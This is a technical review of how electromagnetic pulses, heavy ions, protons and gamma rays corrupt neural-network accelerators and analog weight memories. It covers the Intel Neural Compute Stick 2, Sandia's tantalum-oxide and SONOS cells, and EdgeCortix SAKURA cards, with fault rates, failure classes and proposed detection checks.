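The damage to a neural network depends on how many weights each successful pulse changes, as well as how often pulses succeed. A pulse on Liu's newer DRAM chip corrupted 161 bytes at one position and more than 4,096 at others; the team stopped counting at 4,096. One pulse on Breier's SRAM corrupted about 630,000 bytes. Even if a designer chose SRAM for its low error rate in Liu's comparison, one well-placed pulse could still corrupt the whole network.

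## Electromagnetic pulses on a commercial inference stick

A working accelerator holds instructions, settings and intermediate results as well as weights, unlike the memory chip that Breier and colleagues pulsed. Two teams have fired pulses at one such accelerator, the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, which plugs into a USB port and runs neural networks for a small computer such as a Raspberry Pi.

The stick's processor, the Myriad X, is about eight millimetres square. Sixteen vector processors do most of the arithmetic, a few simpler cores handle control and communication, and on-chip memory holds intermediate results. Intel's OpenVINO software compiles a trained network and sends it over USB to the stick's memory, where it stays while the host computer sends pictures one at a time. Intel has not published the chip's layout or a way to inspect its internal state, so experimenters must infer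 what a pulse did from the network's outputs.

### Bursts of pulses on a digit network

Bhasin, Jap and colleagues reported in *Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2025) that pulses could make the stick misclassify MNIST digits. They removed its plastic case but left the chip's package closed. They wanted to hit the network's last step, softmax, but inference time varied and they couldn't tell when the stick would reach it. So they fired bursts of 50 pulses to cover the whole inference. They also expected to need several faults, because an earlier attack had taken 21 bit flips to defeat a small image classifier.

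The team scanned the chip on a grid of 49 positions and made 10 million injections in all. Most of the resulting faults crashed the program or kept the model from loading. Over 100 repetitions with settings that had worked, 21% of injections caused a misclassification, 32% caused a system error and 47% produced no successful fault.

The misclassifications came in two kinds. In one, a few values in the first fully connected layer jumped from around −2 to between 2,044 and 2,047, and the network gave a wrong digit a probability of exactly 1. In the other, many values after the second convolutional layer shifted by about 1 on average and by 6 at most. For one picture, such a fault lowered the probability the network gave to the digit 5 from 98% to 24%, while 3 received 34%.

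All these values are intermediate results, so readers cannot tell from them whether a stored weight had changed. The team also did not report whether the stick got the next picture wrong.

### Four outcomes of a single pulse

Kučerák, Breier and Hou, who had pulsed the memory chip, studied lasting damage in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*. They fired single pulses at the stick while it held ResNet-18, ResNet-50 or VGG-11. Without a pulse, these networks correctly classified 72%, 78% and 71% of a fixed set of 512 ImageNet photographs.

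In each trial, the host loaded the model, checked it on one photograph with a known answer and then ran it on the 512 photographs. The pulse came either one second after the stick started processing the 512 photographs or one second before, while it was idle. The host then reloaded the model so that any damage would not carry over to the next trial.

A search program first looked for effective positions and voltages in about 16,000 trials. Because such a search favours settings that cause faults, its results would exaggerate the fault rate. Kučerák and colleagues therefore chose one productive spot and fired 256 pulses there for each network and timing, with a coil one millimetre wide at 348 volts. They sorted the results into four classes:

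- Unchanged: accuracy stays within one percentage point of normal.
- Minor loss: accuracy changes by between 1 and 50 points.
- Lasting collapse: accuracy falls by more than 50 points and stays down until the host reloads the model.
- Device failure: the stick hangs, disconnects or reports an error, and the host has to cut its power.

| Network | Stick when pulsed | Unchanged | Minor loss | Lasting collapse | Device failure |
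|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | running | 146 | 1 | 61 | 48 |
| ResNet-50 | running | 122 | 7 | 79 | 48 |
| VGG-11 | running | 64 | 41 | 48 | 103 |
| ResNet-18 | idle | 175 | 0 | 47 | 34 |
| ResNet-50 | idle | 138 | 0 | 68 | 50 |
| VGG-11 | idle | 91 | 60 | 75 | 30 |

Lasting collapse occurred in 18% to 31% of trials, depending on the row, and left accuracy below 5%. The stick kept returning answers in the usual form and reported no error, so this is silent data corruption. Reloading the model restored normal accuracy every time, so the pulse had not damaged the chip. The team compares lasting collapse to a single-event upset and device failure to a single-event functional interrupt.

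In trials with minor losses, the error sometimes disappeared when the stick classified the same photograph again and sometimes remained. The team says the lasting errors typically changed the answer for only one or two photographs. Those trials would count as unchanged under the team's threshold of one percentage point, or about five photographs, so the "unchanged" column probably includes some small persistent faults.

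The table only weakly supports Kučerák and colleagues' argument that designers could make a device more reliable by choosing the right network. VGG-11 had the lowest rate of collapse on a running stick (19%) and the highest on an idle one (29%). Much of this reversal comes from device failures, because a stick that has hung cannot show a collapse. Without those trials, VGG-11 collapsed 31% of the time on a running stick and 33% on an idle one, and suffered a minor loss 27% of the time on both. The timing of the pulse mainly affected how often the stick failed.

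For both timings, ResNet-50 collapsed more often than ResNet-18, and VGG-11 had minor losses far more often than either. The team suggests that VGG-11's very wide final layers absorb some of the damage. This fits the memory-chip experiment, in which VGG-11 with INT8 weights lost almost no accuracy when the pulse hit its largest layer.

### A pulse while the stick is idle

An idle stick is not calculating anything, so a pulse can affect later answers only by changing something the stick stores, such as weights, instructions or settings.

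The idle result matters because a device may check its model only when loading it. A security camera, for example, could load its network in the morning, verify the copy and then wait for someone to walk past. If a pulse corrupts the stored model during the wait, the camera uses the damaged copy for every later answer, possibly for as long as it stays on.

VGG-11 had similar results whether the stick was running or idle, which suggests that much of the damage during inference also came through stored data. The ResNets never suffered a minor loss of accuracy when the stick was idle. The team thinks this is because damage to their stored data either hits something redundant or breaks a step that most answers depend on.

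However, few places on the chip were vulnerable while it was idle. When the researchers pulsed an idle stick at 2,750 random positions and heights, only three trials produced a clear collapse. They found many more sensitive places in a similar scan of a running stick. An attacker would therefore have to find the right spot, and a stray disturbance would have to hit it by chance.

### Two patterns of collapse

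Kučerák and colleagues recorded all thousand category scores for each photograph in 22 collapses of ResNet-50. Without a fault, the network's scores lie between about −10 and 30. In 12 of the collapses, some scores reached 1,023.5 or −1,023.5, apparently the limits of the stick's number format, and the network put every photograph into the same category. That category differed between collapses even though the pulse settings were the same.

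In the other ten, the scores stayed within their normal range, but the network's answers were concentrated in fewer categories, about 350 instead of 640. The most common category accounted for 8% of photographs instead of 0.4%. For about 23% of photographs, the network still gave the same answer as the reloaded network.

Scores at the limit suggest that a value earlier in the calculation became very large and carried through to the output. A wrong scaling factor could cause this, as Gongye and Fei found on AMD's accelerator. Scores in the normal range suggest damage that only biases the calculation, perhaps in the weights of the last layers.

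The team describes this distinction as new, but Bhasin and colleagues found two kinds of misclassification that seem very similar to these. One had a few values near 2,047 and all the probability on one digit, and the other had moderate shifts that spread the probability across digits. Because 1,023.5 is exactly half of 2,047, both teams may have hit the same numerical limit at different scales.

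The 23% agreement is hard to reconcile with the accuracy after a collapse. An undamaged ResNet-50 classifies 78% of photographs correctly, so a damaged one that agrees with it on 23% of them should be right on about 18%. In the trials with a running stick, accuracy after a collapse was only 2% to 3%. Since 512 photographs cannot fall into 640 categories, the recordings must come from a different run, where the damage may have been milder.

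Even the 2% to 3% may overstate what the damaged network could still do. If the figure covers all 512 photographs, it includes those that the stick classified in the second before the pulse, and about 16 of those would be enough to explain it. The team instead takes the figure as a sign that some outputs kept part of their structure.

The researchers cannot tell whether the pulse corrupted the weights, the compiled instructions or configuration data such as scaling factors and buffer addresses. All three are loaded with the model and stay in place until the next load, so recovery after a reload is consistent with corruption in any of them.

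Separate software messages triggered the pulse and started the inference, with a delay of some milliseconds that the team did not measure directly. The team therefore could not aim the pulse at a particular layer or use its timing to locate the error. It plans to modify OpenVINO to output the intermediate results after a collapse, which could show where the calculation first goes wrong.

Wrong answers clustered at two coil positions about seven millimetres apart, while pulses between them mostly made the stick fail. The team suspects that control circuits lie in the middle of the chip, with arithmetic and memory on either side, but it cannot confirm this without the chip's layout. A coil four millimetres wide, which covers much of the chip, caused only device failures at higher voltages.

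### How far the rates apply

All the rates come from a single stick, and another might have its sensitive spots elsewhere or need a different voltage. The researchers chose their test spot because it had produced many wrong answers and few device failures, so the 18% to 31% rates apply to pulses at a known weak point. They also cooled the stick with a fan because overheating had changed the fault rates in early tests.

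The results were repeatable at a fixed setting. The team tested another spot with 64 pulses on each of two days. Ten collapses occurred each day, and none of the four counts differed by more than one between days.

Kučerák and colleagues did not run an equally long series of trials without pulses, so they cannot rule out other causes for some failures, such as heat or a faulty USB connection. Their random scan of the idle stick makes other causes unlikely for the collapses. If collapses had occurred at the table's rates regardless of the pulse, the scan's 2,750 trials would have produced about 500 or more instead of three. The missing control matters more for VGG-11's minor losses, which a slight drift in the equipment could more easily cause.

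### What an application can check

OpenVINO cannot read the weights back from the stick, so the host cannot verify them with a checksum. Kučerák and colleagues propose safeguards that work without changing Intel's software. A watchdog timer can restart the stick when it does not answer in time. The host can also send reference images with known answers at intervals, reload the model, or compare answers from several devices.

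| Check | Device failure | Lasting collapse | Small lasting fault | Error in a single inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watchdog | caught | missed | missed | missed |
| Reference images | caught if the stick gives no answer | usually caught at the next check | mostly missed | missed |
| Scheduled reload | not repaired if the stick has hung | repaired, but not detected | repaired, but not detected | missed |
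| Separate devices | caught | caught when answers differ | caught when answers differ | caught when answers differ |

The team used a watchdog with a five-second limit, and cutting the USB power restored the stick after every failure. The team also used reloading throughout, but did not measure how many faults the proposed checks would catch together.

One reference image is a weak test for collapses in which scores stay in their normal range. If 23% of answers stay the same after such a collapse, a test with one image has about a 23% chance of missing it. Repeating the test with the same image would not help, because the damage persists and the answer would be the same. Three different images would lower the chance of a miss to about 1% if their answers changed independently, but the answers for easily recognised images might well all stay the same. The host could also compare all the scores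 with stored ones, which might reveal damage that doesn't change the top answer.

Detecting small faults takes many more images. The host would need about 150 reference images to have a 95% chance of noticing a fault that changes 2% of answers. Even then, it would discover the fault only at the next check, after the application had used some wrong answers.

If two devices disagree, at least one is wrong. With three, the host can take the majority answer. Comparing devices is the only one of these checks that can catch an error confined to a single inference. It fails when the devices agree on a wrong answer, which could happen if one disturbance reached them all. It also multiplies the hardware cost.

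Running the same picture twice on one stick would be cheaper, but both runs would use the same damaged model. A 1990s experiment illustrates the problem. In *Integration and Comparison of Three Physical Fault Injection Techniques*, Karlsson, Folkesson and colleagues exposed the processor of a control computer to heavy ions. The computer ran each task twice and compared the results, but 48 of 9,036 errors still led to an undetected wrong message.

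The researchers suspected a latch-up that made both runs wrong in the same way. They added a third run on fixed inputs with known results, and none of the next 5,016 errors escaped detection, compared with about 27 expected at the earlier rate. They caution that the software change itself might have made the difference.

### Whether a pulse can replace a particle beam

Engineers who test a chip with heavy ions need accelerator time and usually have to remove the chip's package. An electromagnetic pulse generator fits on a workbench, works through the closed package, and lets the experimenter choose where to aim. Kučerák and colleagues put the cost per pulse several orders of magnitude below that of neutron testing. They cite Colin O'Flynn's argument that pulses cause many of the same kinds of fault as other disturbances.

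O'Flynn has a commercial connection to the method. *Bam The Bam* (O'Flynn, 2021) gives a contact address at NewAE Technology, which makes the pulse generator that both teams used. The company's *Whitepaper* on automotive safety promotes the generator as easier to fit into a laboratory than a particle accelerator.

NASA's heavy-ion and proton tests of the same stick, which the pulse study does not cite, provide better support (Casey, Wyrwas and Austin, 2022, *Recent Radiation Test Results on COTS AI Edge Processing ASICs*). Some particles changed the network's scores, with or without changing its answer. Others caused persistent wrong answers or made the stick hang. The pulses caused broadly the same failures.

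NASA counts both persistent wrong answers and hangs as functional interrupts, whereas the pulse study compares persistent wrong answers to single-event upsets. Readers therefore can't tell from NASA's interrupt rate how many interrupts were silent. The NASA team could not identify the vulnerable parts of the chip either.

Ions and electromagnetic pulses can cause similar symptoms in different ways. An ion disturbs only the circuits near its track, whereas a pulse acts through the supply wiring and can disturb many circuits at once. If a pulse corrupts many bits together, it will probably cause collapses more often than a single ion would.

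Karlsson and colleagues compared heavy ions with electromagnetic bursts on their control computer. Heavy ions produced the widest range of errors and the most undetected ones. Bursts from a probe above the processor produced almost only false interrupt signals, and slight changes in voltage could give very different results. The errors were more varied when wires were attached to the circuit as antennas. These bursts lasted 15 milliseconds, about 100,000 times as long as the pulses on the stick, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the effects of a small modern coil.

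The strongest objection is that pulses cannot predict how often a device will fail in use. To get that rate from a beam test, engineers multiply the cross-section by the natural flux of particles where the device will work:

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{N_{\text{errors}}}{\Phi_{\text{beam}}} \times \phi_{\text{natural}}$$

*Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) used a beam that delivered 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, compared with 13 per square centimetre per hour at sea level. One day in the beam equals about 2.7 million years of natural exposure. The researchers kept errors below one per thousand program runs so that multiple corruptions in one run would be very unlikely, as in normal use. Electromagnetic pulses have no fluence or natural flux, so the 18% to 31% range for pulses cannot be converted into a failure rate in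 this way.

Casey and colleagues estimated from the beam tests that heavy ions would cause 0.083 functional interrupts per day, or one every 12 days, on a stick in geosynchronous orbit or interplanetary space when solar activity is low. Protons would add about one every nine months. In *Proton single-event effects tolerance testing of a vision processing unit*, Badat (2025) measured cross-sections of 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁹ cm² for the Myriad X with 66 MeV protons. Space agencies need such measurements to approve a chip for a mission. ESA (2023) reports that proton tests showed that the older Myriad 2 was suitable for low Earth orbit.

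Testing with pulses also can't show how damage builds up with radiation dose. NASA exposed six powered sticks to gamma rays, and none could connect to the host by the end of the step to 25 kilorads, although their networks' accuracy had not changed. The team concluded that the USB controller had failed and that the Myriad X was not the weakest part.

Kučerák and colleagues accept that their results cannot predict error rates in use and that pulses do not replace a neutron test where one is possible. They expect other disturbances to produce the same four types of outcome, and NASA's results broadly support this. Pulses are therefore most useful for testing the software around the accelerator. At a known weak spot, an engineer can cause a collapse in about one attempt in four and check whether the reference images reveal it. Finding out how often collapses will happen in service still requires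 a beam test.

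## Heavy ions on analog memory that holds weights

Analog memory stores each weight as a conductance, so a particle can shift the weight by a thousandth or double it, rather than flip a bit as it can in digital memory. Engineers like analog memory because it saves energy. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States cite an analysis in which its performance per watt is about a hundred times that of digital hardware. Sandia wants to use it in satellites and has been testing it in ion beams for years.

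### A grid of cells that multiplies

The cells sit where the rows and columns of a grid of wires cross, an arrangement called a crossbar. As *RACE-AIMC* (2026) explains, a crossbar multiplies a layer's whole weight matrix by its input vector in one physical step. If V_i is the input voltage on row i and G_ij is the conductance of the cell where row i meets column j, the current from column j is

$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij} V_i$$

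Suppose a column has two cells, with conductances of 300 and 500 microsiemens, and their rows carry 0.1 and 0.2 volts. The column delivers 30 + 100 = 130 microamperes. If radiation raises the second cell's conductance by 10%, the column delivers 140 microamperes, an error of about 8%.

A conductance cannot be negative, so the design in *Memristor-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) uses two cells per weight and subtracts one conductance from the other. This makes small weights easy to distort. For example, a pair of cells at 500 and 490 µS represents a weight of 10 µS, and a 2% rise in the first cell's conductance doubles that weight. The error is still small compared with the network's largest weights.

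### Displaced atoms in tantalum oxide

Jacobs-Gedrim, Hughart and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Heavy Ion Radiation on the Classification Accuracy After Training*, tested resistive memory cells made at Sandia. Each cell is one micrometre square and contains a 15-nanometre film of tantalum oxide between metal layers. The film insulates until a one-time voltage creates a thin conducting filament, rich in tantalum and poor in oxygen, through it. A negative pulse then oxidises a small part of the filament and raises the cell's resistance, and a positive pulse lowers it again. Weak pulses change the conductance in small steps, so the cell can hold an analog weight.

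The team fired 2.5 MeV silicon ions at the cells to cause displacement damage, in which an ion knocks atoms out of their places. A displaced oxygen atom leaves a vacancy, and vacancies make the oxide conduct better. In the high-resistance state, the oxidised part of the filament blocks the current, so new vacancies there open a path and lower the resistance. New vacancies have little effect in the low-resistance state because the filament is already full of them.

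The researchers tested twelve cells, six in each state. Half of each group had a 4-kilohm resistor in series, which the team had expected to improve radiation tolerance. They exposed the cells in five steps, from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁴ ions per square centimetre, so between a hundred and a million ions crossed each cell. Only the last step consistently lowered the resistance of the six high-resistance cells. The low-resistance cells did not change. (One sentence in the manuscript reports a drop for them too, but its abstract and discussion report none, and neither does the abstract of the published version, *Training a Neural Network on Analog TaOx ReRAM Devices*.)

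Jacobs-Gedrim and colleagues think the cells tolerate so many ions because the part of the filament that controls the resistance is only nanometres in size. If it were ten nanometres across, about one ion would pass through it at a fluence of 10¹² ions per square centimetre, and about a hundred at 10¹⁴. For the highest fluence, their simulation gave 5.7 × 10²⁰ oxygen vacancies, presumably per cubic centimetre, which is roughly one for every hundred oxygen atoms in the film.

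This beam was very different from those used to test chips for bit flips. The ions had crossed more than a micrometre of other material before they reached the oxide, and by then they were slow enough to displace many atoms while freeing few electrons. The team's figures imply a LET of about 0.13 in the oxide, hundreds of times lower than that of a typical xenon beam. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the sudden bursts of charge that upset digital memory.

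### Training a simulated network on damaged cells

Sandia used measurements of these cells to simulate a neural network, rather than building one from them. Before the first exposure and after each one, the team gave every cell 1,000 positive pulses and 1,000 negative ones, measured its conductance after each pulse, and repeated the cycle 20 times. Sandia's CrossSim program turned the measurements into a table of how far a pulse moves the conductance from any starting value, including the random variation. It then simulated a network learning to recognise MNIST digits. Whenever training required a change to a weight, the program used the table to work out how far a real cell's conductance would have moved.

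Ideally, every pulse would change a cell's conductance by the same amount, but in a real tantalum-oxide cell the change depends on the conductance before the pulse. The planned hardware updates all its cells at once without reading them first, so it cannot correct for this variation, and training suffers. Radiation could make the problem worse even in a cell whose resistance looks normal.

| State during irradiation | Series resistor | Resistance | Accuracy after training |
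|---|---|---|---|
| High resistance | none | falls at 10¹⁴ | lower at 10¹⁴ |
| High resistance | 4 kilohms | falls at 10¹⁴ | lower at 10¹⁴ |
| Low resistance | none | no change | no significant change |
| Low resistance | 4 kilohms | no change | lower at 10¹⁴ |

The team found no significant effect on accuracy in any group at fluences from 10¹⁰ to 10¹³ ions per square centimetre. It published the accuracies only as plots, without numerical values. The plot for high-resistance cells without a resistor has an accuracy scale from 74% to 86%, so even the highest fluence reduced accuracy by at most about 12 percentage points.

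In the last row of the table, accuracy fell although the measured resistance had not changed. The team concludes that resistance is an imperfect guide to how well a cell works as an analog weight. The resistor may also have hidden a change in the cells' resistance. At their most conductive, the cells had a resistance of only about 700 ohms, and a small change in that is hard to detect when the resistor adds another 4,000 ohms.

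These accuracies also have limited relevance to satellites. The simulated networks learned their weights after the radiation had damaged the cells, so training could partly compensate for the damage, whereas a satellite would more likely carry a network trained on the ground. *Effect of Radiation on the Classification Accuracy of a Neural Network* (2018), an earlier summary of the work, states that a network would need retraining after a large dose, but the team did not measure how much accuracy the network would lose before retraining. Each group contained only three cells, and the team reported the best accuracy each simulated network reached at any point in training.

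### Dose that builds up in every cell

Radiation can also change weights without displacing atoms. Total ionizing dose is the energy per unit mass that radiation has deposited in a material by freeing electrons. It is usually measured in rads, where one rad is 0.01 joules per kilogram. A single heavy ion releases a lot of charge in a few cells at once, whereas a dose of gamma rays makes a vast number of small deposits across the whole chip, which causes all the weights to drift gradually and together.

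A Sandia-led team studied this in SONOS memory, a relative of flash that traps electrons in a layer of silicon nitride. The team took its measurements on ordinary digital chips. It exposed 16 million cells to cobalt-60 gamma rays in steps up to 500 kilorads (krad), and cells holding a 0 remained easy to tell from cells holding a 1 throughout.

The researchers had to rely on a model for analog weights. They fitted equations for the trapped charge to the measurements and used the equations to predict how cells between the two digital states would drift. Each simulated 8-bit weight was the difference between the currents of two cells, each with 128 possible levels. In the model, radiation pushes every cell toward a neutral point where the electric field that separates the freed charges disappears. The researchers assigned the weight zero to that point, so zero weights stay at zero and all others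 shrink toward it.

They tried two ways of storing the weights, with zero either at the lowest current or in the middle of the range:

| Network and task | Accuracy before | Dose for a 10% loss, zero at lowest current | Dose for a 10% loss, zero at middle current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 70 krad | 40 krad |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 16 krad | 13 krad |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.6% | 12 krad | 9 krad |

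CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Storing zero at the lowest current works better partly because one cell of each pair is then always at the neutral point, and only the other drifts.

The researchers attribute the sensitivity of the two ResNets mainly to their depth. Random errors partly cancel across layers, but here every layer weakens the signal. In a simple chain of 50 layers that each lose 1%, the final signal would be about 40% too small. The plain network also had five times as many weights as ResNet-56, and this redundancy might have protected it. But ResNet-50 has the most weights of the three and tolerated the least radiation, which favours depth as the explanation.

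The simulation left out read noise, programming errors and damage to the surrounding circuits, so a real chip might fail sooner. Xiao, Wilson and colleagues later addressed the weakest part of this evidence in *Total ionizing dose response of 128 analog states in computational charge-trap memory* (2024). They stored all 128 levels in an array of about 128,000 cells and measured the drift up to 1,500 krad, but they still simulated the networks.

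SONOS cells that hold digital bits reliably at 500 krad can lower a network's accuracy by a tenth at 9 krad when the same kind of cell stores analog weights. An earlier summary by Jacobs-Gedrim and colleagues suggested that resistive memory might withstand displacement damage better when it stores analog weights than when it stores digital data, because neural networks tolerate errors. The SONOS results are a reason not to extend that idea to other memories or to ionizing dose.

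Resistive cells seem to tolerate much higher doses, probably because they do not store a weight as trapped charge. In the simulations in *Radiation Effects Modeling and Analysis in RRAM* (2025), they tolerated up to 30,000 krad. According to the Sandia team's figures, its tantalum-oxide cells had absorbed about 21,000 krad after 10¹³ ions per square centimetre, with no significant effect on accuracy.

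### Single strikes on charge-trap cells

In *Single event effects induced by heavy ions in SONOS charge trapping memory* (2021), Xiao, Bennett and colleagues exposed SONOS chips to krypton ions with a LET of 51. About three million of the cells held trapped electrons. After a million ions per square centimetre, 195 of these cells had lost an unusual amount of charge. After ten million, the count was 1,775 in one run and 2,483 in another. Empty cells showed no effect.

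The pattern suggested that a direct hit does little to a SONOS cell. The team hypothesizes that energy spreads sideways from the ion's track and frees electrons in nearby cells, with less effect at greater distances. If so, one ion could leave several neighbouring weights wrong by different amounts.

Most of these shifts would not flip a bit in digital memory. At the low end of the LET range, none of six million bits flipped, while the number of shifted cells fell only roughly in proportion to the LET. The team counted a cell as shifted only if its threshold voltage, which reflects the trapped charge, had dropped more than five standard deviations below the average. That cutoff is sensible for digital memory, but a smaller shift could matter in a cell that has to hold one of 128 levels. The team did not store a network on the chip, so the effect on a network's accuracy is unknown.

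Ions can also hit the transistors that connect cells to the wires. *Soft Error Analysis of RRAM 1T1R Compute In Memory Core* (2024) models the brief current that a strike creates in these transistors and calculates how large a crossbar of resistive cells can be before that current causes an error. The stored conductance would be intact afterwards, so this is a transient fault. Sandia could not have detected such a fault in its tantalum-oxide cells because it measured the cells only after each exposure.

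### A newer cell, and the fluences in space

Sandia and its university partners have since turned to electrochemical memory (ECRAM), in which a gate adds oxygen vacancies to a conducting channel or removes them. Vacancies throughout the channel, rather than a thin filament, store the weight. In *Heavy-Ion-Induced Displacement Damage Effects on WOx ECRAM*, Marinella, Bennett and colleagues (2024) fired 1 MeV gold ions at two tungsten oxide ECRAM cells. Neither cell changed much up to about 10¹¹ ions per square centimetre, but beyond that, conductance rose with the number of vacancies.

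After exposure to 10¹³ ions per square centimetre, the first cell's resistance had fallen from 2.82 to 1.16 megohms, which would make the weight it stored about 2.4 times as large. By the next morning it had partly recovered, to 1.40 megohms, without treatment, while the unexposed neighbour had barely changed. Some of the vacancies may have disappeared overnight, though the team is not sure of the mechanism.

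The experiment included no neural network. The channels were about half a millimetre across, so hundreds of millions of ions crossed each one at a fluence of 10¹¹ ions per square centimetre, and the measurements show an average effect. In a cell a micrometre wide, a single ion would cause a much larger share of the damage.

All these fluences are far above those in space. Roughly a million cosmic-ray ions heavier than helium cross a square centimetre of open space each year, so a fluence of 10¹⁴ per square centimetre would take about a hundred million years to accumulate. Texas Instruments (2022) ended a heavy-ion test of a commercial chip at 10⁷.

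The number of ions is only a rough guide to the damage, because a slow, heavy ion displaces many more atoms than a fast, light one. In *Radiation-induced resistance changes in TaOx and TiO2 memristors*, Hughart, Lohn and colleagues saw resistance change above 10¹⁰ tantalum ions per square centimetre, a ten-thousandth of the silicon fluence that affected Sandia's later cells. Most cosmic rays are very fast and displace few atoms each. In many orbits, protons cause more of the displacement damage. Marinella and colleagues estimate that one of their gold ions causes as much displacement damage as 100,000 protons of 10 MeV. Their limit of 10¹¹ gold ions per square centimetre then corresponds to 10¹⁶ protons, or about 30 million per square centimetre every second for ten years. Displaced atoms are therefore unlikely to ruin either kind of oxide cell on an ordinary mission.

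Ionizing dose is a more realistic concern for SONOS weights. The Sandia-led team judges that a tolerance of 10 to 100 krad may be enough for geosynchronous orbit. For deep-space missions, the team proposes rewriting the weights at intervals. The spacecraft would need an intact digital copy of the weights to do this.

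## Commercial AI chips in heavy-ion beams

Sandia's analog arrays are still laboratory devices, while the AI chips already flying on satellites are commercial digital ones designed for cameras and computers on the ground. *Accelerating AI and Computer Vision for Satellite Pose Estimation* (2024) notes that Intel's Myriad 2 flew on the European Space Agency's small Φ-Sat-1 satellite. To find out how such a chip behaves in space, engineers run a neural network on it in an ion beam and check its outputs. This test shows how often the chip fails, but seldom which bit an ion flipped.

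### Getting the ions to the circuit

*Ultra-high energy heavy ion testing* (Garcia Alia, Fernandez Martinez and Kastriotou, 2018) compares the ions in space with those in a typical test beam. Cosmic-ray ions are most numerous at around 500 MeV per nucleon (proton or neutron). A typical test accelerator delivers about 10 MeV per nucleon, and its ions stop after about 100 micrometres of silicon. A chip's package would stop them before they reached a transistor, so engineers have to open it. Many modern chips are also mounted upside down on their boards, so the ions have to enter through the back of the silicon, which engineers must first grind thin.

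A tester varies the LET mainly by changing the ion. NASA (2014) listed the beams available at two American accelerators, including these:

| Ion | Energy per nucleon | LET on entering silicon | Depth reached in silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neon | 15 MeV | 2.5 | 316 µm |
| Argon | 15 MeV | 7.7 | 229 µm |
| Krypton | 15 MeV | 25.4 | 170 µm |
| Gold | 15 MeV | 80.2 | 155 µm |
| Xenon | 25 MeV | 38.9 | 286 µm |
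| Xenon | 15 MeV | 47.3 | 156 µm |
| Xenon | 10 MeV | 58.8 | 90 µm |

The three xenon beams differ in LET because slower ions deposit more energy per micrometre. The slower beams also do not reach as deep.

NASA faced this trade-off when it tested SAKURA-II, an AI accelerator card from the Japanese company EdgeCortix. A specialist laboratory opened the chip and thinned its silicon to 100 micrometres (Roffe, Stansberry and colleagues, *EdgeCortix SAKURA-II Machine-Learning Accelerator SEE Heavy Ion Test Report*, 2025). The slowest xenon ions in the table would have stopped inside that layer. The team used the 25 MeV beam at Texas A&M University, which limited the highest LET to 40.9. The laboratory also mapped the thickness across the chip, which matters because the LET at the circuit depends on how much silicon the ion has crossed.

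### Counting what goes wrong

A one-inch opening in front of the SAKURA-II card narrowed the beam to roughly the size of the accelerator chip, leaving the host computer and the card's 16 GB of DRAM outside the beam. The card ran either ResNet-50 on a photograph of a cat or YOLOv5m, which locates and labels objects, on a photograph of giraffes and geese. The picture stayed the same throughout each run, so an undisturbed network would produce the same confidence scores every time. The team counted any departure from those scores as an upset.

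The team classed an upset as tolerable if the labels stayed correct and only the scores or boxes changed slightly. An upset was persistent if it lasted for five or more inferences, needed a restart, or made the network report too many objects. In a functional interrupt, the card stopped communicating or could no longer write out its data. Latch-up causes a jump in current, so the team powered the card separately from the host to isolate the current it drew.

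Most runs ended when the card hung. The cross-section for these runs is one divided by the average fluence at which the card fails. For example, a card that hangs after an average of 20,000 ions per square centimetre has a cross-section of 5 × 10⁻⁵ cm². The tester has to notice the hang quickly, because ions that arrive afterwards inflate the fluence and make the card look more robust than it is. Roffe and colleagues attribute the smaller scatter in their SAKURA-II results to having learned the signs of failure in earlier tests.

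### SAKURA-I in a proton beam

Those earlier tests were on SAKURA-I, a card with the same amounts of on-chip memory and DRAM. The first used 200 MeV protons, which pass through a closed package, at a Massachusetts hospital's proton-therapy centre. Roffe, Stansberry and colleagues (2024), in *EdgeCortix SAKURA-I Machine-Learning, PCIe Accelerator SEE Proton Test*, ran YOLOv5 on up to five photographs and classified 126 runs. The counts below follow from their percentages:

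| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 17 | 13.5% |
| Temporary, labels still right | 67 | 53.2% |
| Temporary, wrong labels | 1 | 0.8% |
| Persistent, labels still right | 5 | 4.0% |
| Persistent, wrong labels | 3 | 2.4% |
| Functional interrupt | 33 | 26.2% |

Hangs were far more common than wrong labels, which appeared in only four runs. The shares depend on how many protons the card received in each run. The team did not publish those fluences, so readers can't calculate cross-sections from the table.

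In the one run with a temporary wrong label, the network classified two birds as both "bird" and "hot dog", then was right again on the next inference. When the errors persisted, the network reported objects with high confidence at random places in every photograph until the team switched the host computer off and on. The protons did no lasting damage, but the team cautions that only heavy ions can provide a true survival test.

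### SAKURA-II under heavy ions

NASA tested SAKURA-I in a heavy-ion beam in April and June 2024, and SAKURA-II in September 2025. The two chips had effectively identical cross-sections for functional interrupts. Roffe and colleagues expected this because both chips use the same manufacturing process and ran the same networks.

SAKURA-II completed 21 runs with ResNet-50 and 19 with YOLOv5m. The team saw no latch-up and no damage up to a LET of 40.9 and a fluence of more than ten million ions per square centimetre, and the card worked normally afterwards. Functional interrupts, mostly lost connections with the host, were the most common event. The team fitted their cross-section with a Weibull curve, a standard formula for such measurements:

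$$\sigma(L) = \sigma_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-\left(\frac{L - L_0}{W}\right)^{s}}\right)$$

Here L is the LET, the onset L₀ is 0.9, the width W is 27, the shape s is 0.9 and the limit σ_max is 10⁻⁴ cm². The formula gives about 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ cm² at a LET of 2, 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ at 10 and 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ at 40.9. In the xenon beam, the card would hang after about 13,000 ions per square centimetre on average. It could run a network for only a tiny part of an exposure of ten million ions per square centimetre, so the evidence against latch-up presumably comes from the current measurements and the card's survival.

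The fit is uncertain because most of the published 95% confidence intervals span a factor of six or more. The largest measured cross-section, 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ cm², lies outside its own interval of 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ cm², which suggests a mistake in the table.

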